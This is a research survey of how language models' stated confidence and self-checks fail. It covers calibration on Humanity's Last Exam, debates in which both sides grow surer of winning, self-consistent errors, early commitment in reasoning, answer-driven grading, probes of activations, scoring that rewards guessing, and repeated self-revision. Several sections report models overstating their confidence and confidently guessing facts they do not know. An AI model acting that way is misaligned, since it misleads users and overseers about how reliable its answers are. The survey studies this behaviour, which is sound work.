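Sonnet 4.6's confidence in mathematics predicted correctness no better than chance before it tried the problem, but was fairly informative afterwards. On logic puzzles, answering made its calibration clearly worse. Its AUROC also fell, although the confidence intervals overlap. Kale suggests that a long written argument can create false certainty. On the same puzzles, GPT-5.4's calibration error dropped sharply after it answered, but its AUROC hardly changed, so a filter with an adjustable threshold would have gained almost nothing from the better calibration.

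Kale limited every reply to 450 tokens, which is very short for a difficult puzzle. Current models often write many times that before answering. Some solutions were probably rushed or cut off, so the result for logic puzzles may not hold for models that can reason at length.

### Confidence that rises under opposition

In ordinary use, a model often states its confidence after someone has challenged it in a long exchange. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, studied this with ten models that argued opposite sides of policy questions in 60 three-round debates. After each speech, the model privately stated its chance of winning, and from the second round on it had read its opponent's earlier speeches.

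Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should add up to 100 percent and average 50. The models' average confidence was 72.9 percent at the start and 83.3 percent at the end. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides finished at 75 percent or more. A model may reasonably become more confident if its opponent argues badly, but that can't justify both sides becoming more confident.

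Differences in ability do not explain the rise in confidence. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that the opponent was equally capable, average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When they were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, it rose from 50.0 to 57.1. In that version, o3-mini always opened at exactly 50, which is perfectly calibrated for a debate between copies but does not help predict which copy will win.

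The debates measured models' confidence that they would win an argument, which differs from confidence in an answer that can be checked against a key. The models also had to defend an assigned side, which probably put them under more pressure to sound sure than a model checking a sum. College students in an earlier study also overestimated their chances of winning, at 65 percent on average, though their estimates varied far more. All ten models are now old. The result is still a reason to be careful about when to ask a model for its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own earlier reply, and a model that keeps defending its answer in a long conversation adds more replies containing that answer.

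### Humanity's Last Exam from 2025 to 2026

Humanity's Last Exam has the longest public record of stated confidence on a single set of hard questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam* and found a calibration error above 70 percent in every model they tested. The leading models answered most questions wrongly but still stated high confidence. That April, Han (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors.

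The table continues the record from there. Its August 2025 figures come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, and its latest figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a newer version of the same leaderboard. An encyclopedia article, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale's results for named models in May 2026. The last column is 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is roughly the calibration error the model would have had if it had stated 100 percent confidence every time.

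| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always "100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Most accurate on the leaderboard | 25% | 50 | 75 |
| August 2025 | Lowest calibration error | 20% | 34 | 80 |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Late 2026 | Most accurate on the leaderboard | 55% | 39 | 45 |
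| Late 2026 | Lowest calibration error | 47% | 20 | 54 |

Calibration errors have fallen a lot since early 2025, partly because models have become more accurate. If a model always states 100 percent confidence, its calibration error falls as it gets more questions right, even if it gets no better at recognizing its own mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is 51, close to the 54 it would have had by stating 100 percent on every question. The most accurate model in late 2026 has an error of 39, also fairly close to the 45 it would have had.

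The model with an error of 20 has almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so difficulty cannot explain the gap between their errors. Scale's measure is a root mean square, which can't be smaller than the average overconfidence. This model's average stated confidence was therefore at most about 67 percent, while Gemini's may have been as high as 97. Current models with the same accuracy can evidently differ greatly in how much doubt they express. Newer models are also not always better. In May 2026, Kimi K2.5 had an error of 67 at 24 percent accuracy, which was worse than the error of August 2025's most accurate model, whose accuracy was about the same.

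Two features of the benchmark probably exaggerated the early errors. Its organisers accepted questions only if several leading models of the time had failed them, or had done no better than chance on multiple-choice ones. This selected for questions those models got wrong, including ones they answered confidently. The selection affected later models less. Errors in the answer key, such as those Zhai and colleagues corrected, also made models look more overconfident than they were.

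Scale publishes calibration errors for most models but no AUROC, so readers can tell how far to discount a stated 90 percent but not how many errors a confidence threshold would remove. Some recent entries, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, have no calibration figure.

### Where the number is informative

Overconfidence is common but not universal. Sánchez also gave five of the six models, along with Grok-4.6, a short quiz in which they read values from images of charts. Two models understated their chances. Fable 5 was right 97 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of 89 percent, and Qwen3.8-Max was right 96 percent of the time but stated an average of 90. A confidence threshold of 90 percent would probably have discarded many correct answers to remove three or four errors per model. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence of 98 percent was close to its 97 percent accuracy on the quiz,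 but its average was almost the same with buried evidence, when it was right only 79 percent of the time.

Whether a confidence threshold catches a wrong answer also depends on the kind of error. Two annotators in Kale's study sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers with invented facts or misused theorems had the highest average confidence, 84 percent before the attempt and 76 percent after it. Answers with faulty reasoning had the lowest. A threshold should therefore catch faulty reasoning more readily than invented facts, although the models became somewhat less confident after writing either kind of answer. Signals inside the model may reveal some doubt that its stated confidence does not.

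Stated confidence was least useful on the topic the models probably knew least about. Kale had native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, write 201 questions about regional news. The confidence that GPT-5.4 stated after answering them had an AUROC of 0.58, and Sonnet 4.6's had 0.62. Translating the English trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi changed calibration only modestly, so language alone was not the main problem. The regional questions differed from the translated ones in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate local knowledge as the cause. A developer who set a threshold on English trivia would have had little warning of how poorly it would work on the regional questions. The labelled questions used to set a threshold need to resemble the ones users will ask, including in how obscure the facts are.

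## Why some wrong answers survive every check by the same model

Verdicts, majority votes and confidence thresholds each remove some of a model's wrong answers, but other wrong answers pass all of them. Repeated checks would remove almost every error if each check failed independently. For example, if 40 percent of wrong answers passed any one check, only about 1 percent would pass five independent checks (0.4^5). Suppose instead that a quarter of the wrong answers always pass, while each of the others has a 20 percent chance of passing any one check. Then 40 percent still pass a single check, but just over 25 percent pass all five, and adding more checks can't reduce that below 25 percent. Researchers have offered several explanations for errors of this kind, and more than one may apply to the same answer.

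### Errors left over after filtering

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A filter removes the errors that the model doubts, so the errors that remain are the ones with high confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers with these confidence scores:

| | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Six correct answers | 95, 95, 90, 90, 85, 60 |
| Four wrong answers | 90, 70, 50, 40 |

A confidence threshold of 80 keeps five correct answers and one wrong one, which raises accuracy from 60 to 83 percent. Applying the same threshold again removes none of the six. Average confidence in the wrong answers was 62.5 before filtering, but the remaining wrong answer has a confidence of 90, close to the average of 91 for the remaining correct answers. Someone who sees only these six might conclude that the model gives its errors about as much confidence as its correct answers, although three of its four errors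 scored below the threshold. The AUROC falls from 0.83 over all ten answers to 0.60 over the six.

Any useful filter would leave errors with high confidence, so the confidence of the surviving errors does not by itself show that a model is overconfident. Researchers have to examine the errors before filtering to find that out. In Sánchez's tests with buried documents, models rated their confidence at 80 or above for 72 percent of all their wrong answers before any were removed, so filtering afterward cannot have caused the high confidence. But a reasoning model may already have checked and discarded several candidates before it answers, in which case even its unfiltered errors have passed some of its own checks.

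### One cause for the answer and the verdict

A model that has learned something false, such as a popular myth, may use it both to answer a question and to judge the answer. The most visible sign of this is self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then sampled 15 more answers with moderate randomness. They called an error self-consistent only if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, and inconsistent if any sample differed in meaning.

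They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. This does not prove that the same errors persist as models grow, because larger models may vary their answers less, which would turn some inconsistent errors into self-consistent ones.

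Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors. For each model, they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones. One method was a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict whether an answer is correct. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions and the range of the drop in AUROC across four models and both question sets.

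| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Drop over all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.15–0.23 |
| The model's own judgement, P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.33–0.47 |
| Trained probe | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.06–0.14 |

The agreement method fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors always have perfect agreement, while some correct answers do not, so the errors can look safer than the correct answers and the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The drop in P(True) is more informative because the model judges one answer without seeing any others. This drop is consistent with the idea that whatever produced the error also affects the verdict. But P(True) remained above chance in all eight tests, ranging from 0.53 to 0.75, so the models did not judge these errors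 exactly as they judged correct answers.

The source of the false information is less clear. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but leave the question open. If widespread misconceptions were the main source, different models should share many of these errors. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that two models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, because the 9.6 percent is a share of all those questions, including ones that the Llama model answered correctly. There were probably many of those, since the Llama model is five times larger.

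### Early commitment

In a long solution, a model may settle on a mistaken idea near the start and build everything else on it. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this using 125 browser puzzles that test spatial reasoning, such as moving a sofa around a corner or predicting where a block will land. They examined all 293 failed attempts from one round by three open models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, whose full reasoning they could read. In a sample they read by hand, each failure came from one mistaken idea, often a misreading of the screen. They call this idea the decisive wrong belief. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled every attempt, and one author agreed with 92 percent of the labels in a sample of 50.

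In 68 percent of the attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps, by which point the median attempt had used 18 percent of its reasoning. Later reasoning questioned the belief in 89.4 percent of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5 percent. Attempts that switched to the correct belief almost always did so after the screen showed the puzzle was already lost.

Failure to find the right solution explains only some of these cases. In 58 attempts, the model worked out all or most of the correct solution with supporting evidence, but in 36 of those it went back to its original belief. In one puzzle, it computed where a falling block would land and gave that as its conclusion, but then submitted the cell it had chosen first because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

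In 74 percent of the failed attempts, the model also described a detail that fitted its belief but was not on the screen. This happened in 86 percent of the 36 attempts that rejected a correct solution and 55 percent of the 31 that never questioned the belief. It was also more common in longer attempts, rising from 58 percent in the shortest quarter to 85 percent in the longest. Length may not be the cause, because longer attempts have more room for false statements and probably involve harder puzzles.

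Ding and colleagues calculated the 7.5 percent from failed attempts only, so it isn't the rate at which these models correct their mistakes. An attempt that dropped a wrong belief in time would usually have succeeded and so been excluded from the sample. More reasoning clearly helped some models. When Ding and colleagues raised the effort setting from lowest to highest, Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose from 29.6 to 74.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2 to 83.2 percent, although Gemini 3.8 Flash's barely changed.

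Studies of written mathematics also find that later reasoning rarely changes the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) tracked the candidate answers that eight models produced as they reasoned. More than 90 percent of the reflections confirmed the previous candidate, and usually fewer than 2 percent replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. Many of the confirmed answers were already correct, though, so even a few corrections could fix a large share of the errors. If 95 of 100 candidates were correct, for example, two corrections would fix 40 percent of the errors. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought* (2025) examined the checking that DeepSeek-R1 does after its first answer. This checking rescued only five failed answers, all by correcting just the format.

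An early mistake can also be hard to detect later. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) traced how a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked through competition problems. Errors often arose early and then spread through steps that were each consistent with the one before. A checker that tests only whether each step follows from the last would approve almost every step of such a solution. In some cases the model could still reach the correct answer when it resumed from the same intermediate point, so an early error does not always determine the outcome.

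Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for commitment in token probabilities. A model spreads probability over many tokens when it is unsure what to write next, and puts nearly all of it on one token when it is sure. They measured this uncertainty over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each solution and over the whole solution, then trained a simple classifier to predict failure from each measurement. In what they call committed failure, the model commits early, so the beginning should predict failure better than the whole solution because later tokens add only noise. In what they call persistent uncertainty, the model stays unsure throughout, so the whole solution should be the better predictor.

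They tested 23 combinations of a model and a question set, and classified 14 as committed and nine as persistent. The evidence for the committed pattern is weaker than this count suggests. The average advantage of the early part was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the 14 combinations the uncertainty interval included zero. The advantage was positive in all 14 because the definition of committed required it. They also took the best of several early windows, which makes some advantage likely by chance.

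The distinction would matter for resampling, because a vote among samples can reveal when a model is unsure but not when it takes the same wrong path every time. Thoria and colleagues tested this with 15 samples per question in three combinations, one committed and two persistent. Agreement among samples predicted failure much better than token uncertainty in all three. Adding token uncertainty to agreement should have helped most in the committed case, where agreement ought to mislead, but the gain was smallest there (0.026, against 0.035 and 0.045), and all three gains could be due to chance. These results give the idea little support, though it remains plausible.

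### Judging the reasoning by its answer

A model may also check a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Any flaw in the written steps may then go unnoticed.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, designed a test that graders cannot pass by comparing final answers. They took school and competition mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while leaving the answer intact. In some items they removed a necessary fact from the question, so the solution relied on a premise the question no longer stated. In others they shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Each grader scored solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work, so any score below 3 for a damaged solution counted as correct.

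Nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems. They also graded accurately when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. When the answer was correct but the reasoning was damaged, OpenAI's o1 graded 25.2 percent of solutions correctly, GPT-5 graded 51.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, graded 83.4 percent. The models detected most circular arguments but often overlooked shuffled steps and did badly on missing steps. A group of 195 people, who worked only on the school problems, solved 80.8 percent of them and graded 74.5 percent of the damaged solutions correctly.

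Some of the errors are debatable. One circular solution answers a problem about how many trucks are in a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. It cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" but also notes that 20 plus its double is 60. GPT-6 Astra treated this remark as a valid equation and gave the solution full marks. Sun and colleagues call that justification a rationalisation because the solution never derives the answer. A lenient teacher might agree with the model. Missing steps are also a matter of judgement, and the human graders did little better than chance on them.

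Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the models' written reasoning to see how the models reached their grades. The models often solved the problem first, then either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and explained it away. The exact proportions are uncertain because human labels agreed with the classifier's only 74 percent of the time, and only a summary of the reasoning was available for closed models.

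In a stronger test, Sun and colleagues used activation patching to change the answer inside the model. They took damaged solutions that an open model had accepted and made a second version of each with the answer raised by one, so that 20 became 21. They ran the model on the second version and saved its activations at the answer, then ran it on the original version and replaced the activations at the answer with the saved ones. The text still contained 20, but at that position the model processed the activations produced by 21. The table shows how often its verdict changed from valid to invalid.

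| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced at all layers | Activations replaced at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 70% | 56% | 14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 81% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87% | 86% | 44% |

The steps were the same in both versions, so the answer affects the verdict. But the altered answer, 21, adds a new error because it doesn't follow from the steps. A careful grader who missed the original flaw could still notice this one. The experiment therefore shows that a correct answer helps a flawed solution pass, but not that the models ignored the steps. It also used only four open models.

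The results suggest why asking for a careful, step-by-step check may help less than expected. If the verdict depends mainly on whether the model agrees with the answer, the check is close to a second attempt at the problem and is prone to the same errors as the first. The results do not directly measure how wrong answers survive, because every answer in the main test is correct.

### Knowledge that the model does not report

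A model may carry information that an answer is wrong without using it in its verdict. Kumaran and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B's verdicts on its own trivia answers using a distinction from research on human decisions. In a first-order account of confidence, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. A model that always picks the most probable tokens would then be most confident in whatever it picked, and would have no basis for judging it wrong. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer and can reject it, just as someone who can't recall an actor's name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

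Before asking for the yes-or-no verdict and the second answer, they had the model give a short answer without any reasoning and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model always output the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a different second answer.

Among wrong answers, token probabilities predicted the verdict no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.74. The model therefore had some information about its errors beyond its token probabilities. This means the first-order account is incomplete, since it implies that stated confidence should add nothing to those probabilities.

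The model's activations predicted its verdict far better than its stated confidence and token probabilities did. The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer. This token comes before the request for a verdict, so its activations can reflect only the question and the answer. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted whether the model would reply Y or N with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model tested, the figures were 0.92 and 0.65.

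The probe predicts the model's verdict on an answer, not whether the answer is correct. This result shows that the model has largely settled its judgement before anyone asks for it, and that its stated confidence conveys only part of that judgement. When the model goes on to endorse a wrong answer, the probe mostly predicts that endorsement rather than revealing hidden knowledge that the answer is wrong.

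Other results come closer to doing that. The model later changed some of the wrong answers it had endorsed, and the probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the observable measures. Some endorsed errors therefore came with doubt that did not show in the verdict. Among all the wrong answers the model changed, activations also weakly predicted which new answers would be correct (AUROC 0.61), while stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did no better than chance.

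Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the activations at the line break influence the verdict. They scrambled the answer in the prompt, which reduced d′, a measure of how well the model tells correct answers from wrong ones, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single middle layer raised it to 0.89. Replacing those activations with an average in an otherwise normal run had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

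The model's verdicts varied with the kind of wrong answer it was checking. On the 1,929 questions for which GPT-4o had written wrong answers as foils, the model accepted 59 percent of its own wrong answers, 31 percent of plausible foils, 11 percent of clearly wrong foils on the same topic and 2 percent of unrelated ones. Favouritism towards its own answers could explain the gap, especially since the prompt called a foil "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer", but so could the difference in questions. The model's own errors all come from questions it had failed, while most of the foils belong to questions it had answered correctly, so it could reject many foils because they conflicted with its correct answer. A fairer comparison would use foils only for the questions the model got wrong.

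Both models are open and fairly small by current standards, and the main task required answers of only a few words. A second task, classifying how two statements relate, gave similar results for Gemma. It is unknown whether a frontier model forms its verdict the same way after pages of reasoning.

Tan and colleagues provide a more direct test of unreported knowledge, because they trained their probes on whether answers were correct. On self-consistent errors, the probes separated right from wrong better than P(True) in all eight tests. A probe can succeed by learning which topics in a question set are difficult, so they also trained probes on one question set and tested them on the other. These probes did better than P(True) in seven of the eight tests. Activations therefore seem to contain some information about truth that the model's own judgement leaves out, even for self-consistent errors.

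Sun and colleagues found less encouraging results for reasoning. In GPT-oss-20B, a probe on the activations at the end of a solution identified flawed reasoning with 89 percent accuracy when the model had graded the solution correctly. The probe did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. That result alone proves little, because they had trained the probe only on cases where the verdict matched the truth, so it may have learned to predict the verdict. But a second probe, trained on the accepted flaws as well, still did little better than guessing. In those cases, the model's activations may not have represented the flaw.

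A model can give a confident wrong answer even when it has learned the correct fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that Llama and Gemma models sometimes gave such answers with high probability and little variation. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes these errors from confident errors caused by missing knowledge, and reports that they form a consistent group and are not just noise. The difference matters for checking because a better prompt might bring out knowledge the model has, but cannot supply a fact it never learned.

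### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models answer questions about facts they never learned partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is.

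Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average and gives 36 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, abstaining would still score 60, but guessing would average 28. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining.

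"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces these errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthday of an obscure person, and a model can learn them only by seeing them often enough. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a model whose probabilities are well calibrated after pretraining will give false answers at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A check by the same model has little evidence to use in such cases, because no pattern in the data favours the true date over the other 364.

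Later training could teach the model to admit this ignorance, but scoring models on accuracy discourages such admissions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison OpenAI published in 2023, in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The comparison is consistent with their argument, but it covers one old model and does not show that the scoring rule caused the change.

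In a follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

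They also told the models the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of three and nine points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 and 90 percent sure, respectively. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the consistency check all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Guessing to raise an ordinary test score cannot fully explain this, because the instructions had changed the scoring. Either the models overestimated their chance of being right, or they had learned a habit of answering that the instructions only partly overcame.

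The incentive argument explains why models guess, but it is weaker at explaining why their guesses pass a check. Right-or-wrong scoring gives a model no reason to state high confidence. A model could guess a birthday and then report a 1 percent chance of being right without losing a point. For the guess to survive a filter, training must also make the model state too much confidence or approve its own answers too readily. Sun and colleagues suggest that rewarding final answers also leaves models poor at judging reasoning, but they did not compare training methods.

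### Experiments that separate the explanations

Several of these explanations predict that a model will accept its own wrong answers, so researchers cannot use a high false acceptance rate to distinguish between them. The explanations predict different results when researchers change one part of the process.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left over after filtering | Wrong answers have much lower confidence before filtering than after | Compare all wrong answers with those that pass |
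| One cause for answer and verdict | The model repeats the error in a fresh attempt | Ask again without showing the earlier answer |
| Early commitment | A restart from before the mistake often succeeds | Restart the reasoning at several points |
| Judging by the answer | The verdict follows the answer even when the steps are flawed | Change the answer and the steps separately |
| Unreported knowledge | Activations distinguish accepted errors from correct answers | Train a probe on correctness and test it on accepted errors |
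| Rewards for guessing | Penalties for errors during training reduce confident errors | Train copies of one model with different rewards |

Asking again in a fresh context is the easiest of these tests. In the medical-image experiments by Jin and colleagues, the models usually repeated their error or gave a compatible one, which suggests a shared cause. However, repetition does not rule out early commitment, because a model may take the same wrong first step every time. To check this, researchers could give the model a correct first step and let it continue. If it then reached the right answer and kept it, the first step was the problem. If it returned to the old answer, as the models in *TuringSpace* often did after finding the right solution, the error has a cause other than the order in which the model wrote its reasoning.

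A model may miss its own error because whatever caused the error also affects its check, or because it judges a solution by whether the answer matches its own. Telling these explanations apart requires solutions that the model would not have written. One test is to give it a wrong answer that differs from its own, supported by a persuasive argument with one subtle flaw. A model that compares answers should reject this solution, while a model that follows the argument may accept it. Sun and colleagues ran the reverse test, in which the answer is correct but the steps are flawed. Few studies have used both tests on the same model and problems, so it is hard to say how much each habit contributes.

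The role of training is the least tested. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues trained models with different rewards. In a direct experiment, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding both for correct answers but penalising only one for wrong answers. They would then compare the copies' verdicts and confidence on the same set of wrong answers. Testing each copy on its own errors would bring back the selection problem, because the penalised copy would already have withheld the answers it doubted most.

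## Asking the model to correct its answer

Unlike a filter, which can only withhold a wrong answer, a revision can replace it with a correct one. In the usual procedure, the model answers a question, writes a critique of its answer, and answers again with the critique in its context. Some versions skip the critique and ask the model to reconsider. A revision can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so accuracy rises only if the model corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

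Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often 29 open models corrected wrong answers and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. Two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but one became more accurate overall and the other less.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before revision | 230 of 1,319 (17%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89%) |
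| Wrong answers fixed | 381 (35%) | 122 (35%) |
| Correct answers spoiled | 44 (19%) | 159 (5%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with about eight correct answers for every wrong one, so the answers it spoiled outnumbered the ones it fixed.

The smaller model's 17 percent is suspiciously low. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model solved 46 percent of a harder set of competition problems in one attempt. Zhang's set-up probably lowered the score on first answers, for example through a length limit or the way software extracted the answer, so some of the 381 repairs may not be corrections of faulty reasoning.

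### Accuracy over repeated rounds

Let A be the current accuracy, K the chance that a correct answer stays correct, and R the chance that the model fixes a wrong one. After one round of revision,

next accuracy = A × K + (1 − A) × R.

Suppose a model that is asked to correct its answers keeps 95 percent of the correct ones and fixes 10 percent of the wrong ones. If 50 of 100 answers are correct at first, the model keeps 47.5 of them on average and fixes 5 of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 50 to 52.5 percent. If 80 are correct at first, it keeps 76 and fixes 2, so accuracy falls from 80 to 78 percent.

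Accuracy stops changing when the model spoils as many answers as it fixes. At that level, L, the losses L(1 − K) equal the gains (1 − L)R, which gives

L = R / (1 − K + R).

In the example, L is 0.10 / 0.15, or about 67 percent. Each round multiplies the distance from L by K − R, here 0.85. After five rounds, the model that started at 50 percent reaches 59 percent, and the one that started at 80 percent drops to 73 percent. With more rounds, both approach 67 percent. A strong model therefore needs a K very close to 100 percent to avoid losing accuracy. With the same R, a model at 95 percent accuracy gets worse if it spoils more than about one correct answer in 190.

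Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight question sets. They estimated K and R from a single round, predicted the next few rounds, and compared the prediction with five actual rounds. They judged the fit from graphs, where the predicted and measured curves were close. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0 to 100 percent, its accuracy always converged to the same final value, as the formula predicts.

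The formula assumes that K and R stay constant. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer, which helps because a model that sees the whole exchange may behave differently in later rounds. But even if K and R are constant for each question, their averages can shift when questions differ. Suppose that in each round the model keeps every correct answer and fixes half of the wrong ones on half of the questions, while on the other half it changes 10 percent of correct answers to wrong ones and fixes none. If half of each group is correct at the start, the first round gives an average K of 95 percent and R of 25 percent, and the formula predicts that accuracy will rise towards 83 percent. Accuracy would instead peak at about 65 percent after three rounds and then sink towards 50 percent, as the first group approaches 100 percent correct and the second approaches zero. Improvement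 in one round therefore does not guarantee that more rounds will help. The averages were nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, so this problem was apparently mild there.

### The case against self-correction in 2023

If K is 100 percent, accuracy can never fall, and with repeated revision it tends towards 100 percent as long as R is above zero. Some early studies used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct, which guarantees a K of 100 percent. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure of two such studies with and without the key.

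In one study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions, then reviewed their answers for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. The questions covered school mathematics, common sense (five options per question), and trivia that requires combining several facts.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Revised, with the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
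| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when the answer key was used, and none rose without it. The largest gain was GPT-3.5's on common sense, but two random guesses at each missed question would have produced most of it, raising the score to about 88 percent. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions per set (100 for trivia), so some of its losses amount to a few answers. GPT-3.5's drop on common sense without the key is too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that set often sound relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

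Self-Refine improved results on a task that required writing with a given set of concepts, but the gain came from a weak first prompt. Only the feedback step clearly asked the model to include every concept. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, revision under the same prompts raised the share of concepts included from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model included 81.8 percent of the concepts without revision, and revising those answers lowered the share to 75.1 percent.

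Another method has three copies of a model debate their answers. On school mathematics, two rounds of debate used nine responses and scored 83.0 percent, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2 percent. Debate did better than a single answer, apparently because it combined several attempts rather than because the copies corrected one another.

### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

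Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that much of the harm from revision came from how researchers had asked for it. They said a fair test should set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero and use a prompt that does not hint that the answer is wrong.

In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". Told to find problems with its answer and improve it, the model wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When instead asked to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

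Under both conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the 1,221 common-sense questions rose slightly after revision. It rose from 75.92 to 76.00 percent, a gain of one answer, when the model usually gave its verdict before its reasons. It rose to 76.49 percent, a gain of seven answers, when a modified prompt got the model to give reasons first more often. When the first answer came without written reasoning, revision with reasons first raised accuracy from 75.35 to 75.92 percent, the same score the model got by reasoning before its first answer. These results show that revision does not always lower accuracy, but they are weak evidence that it improves it.

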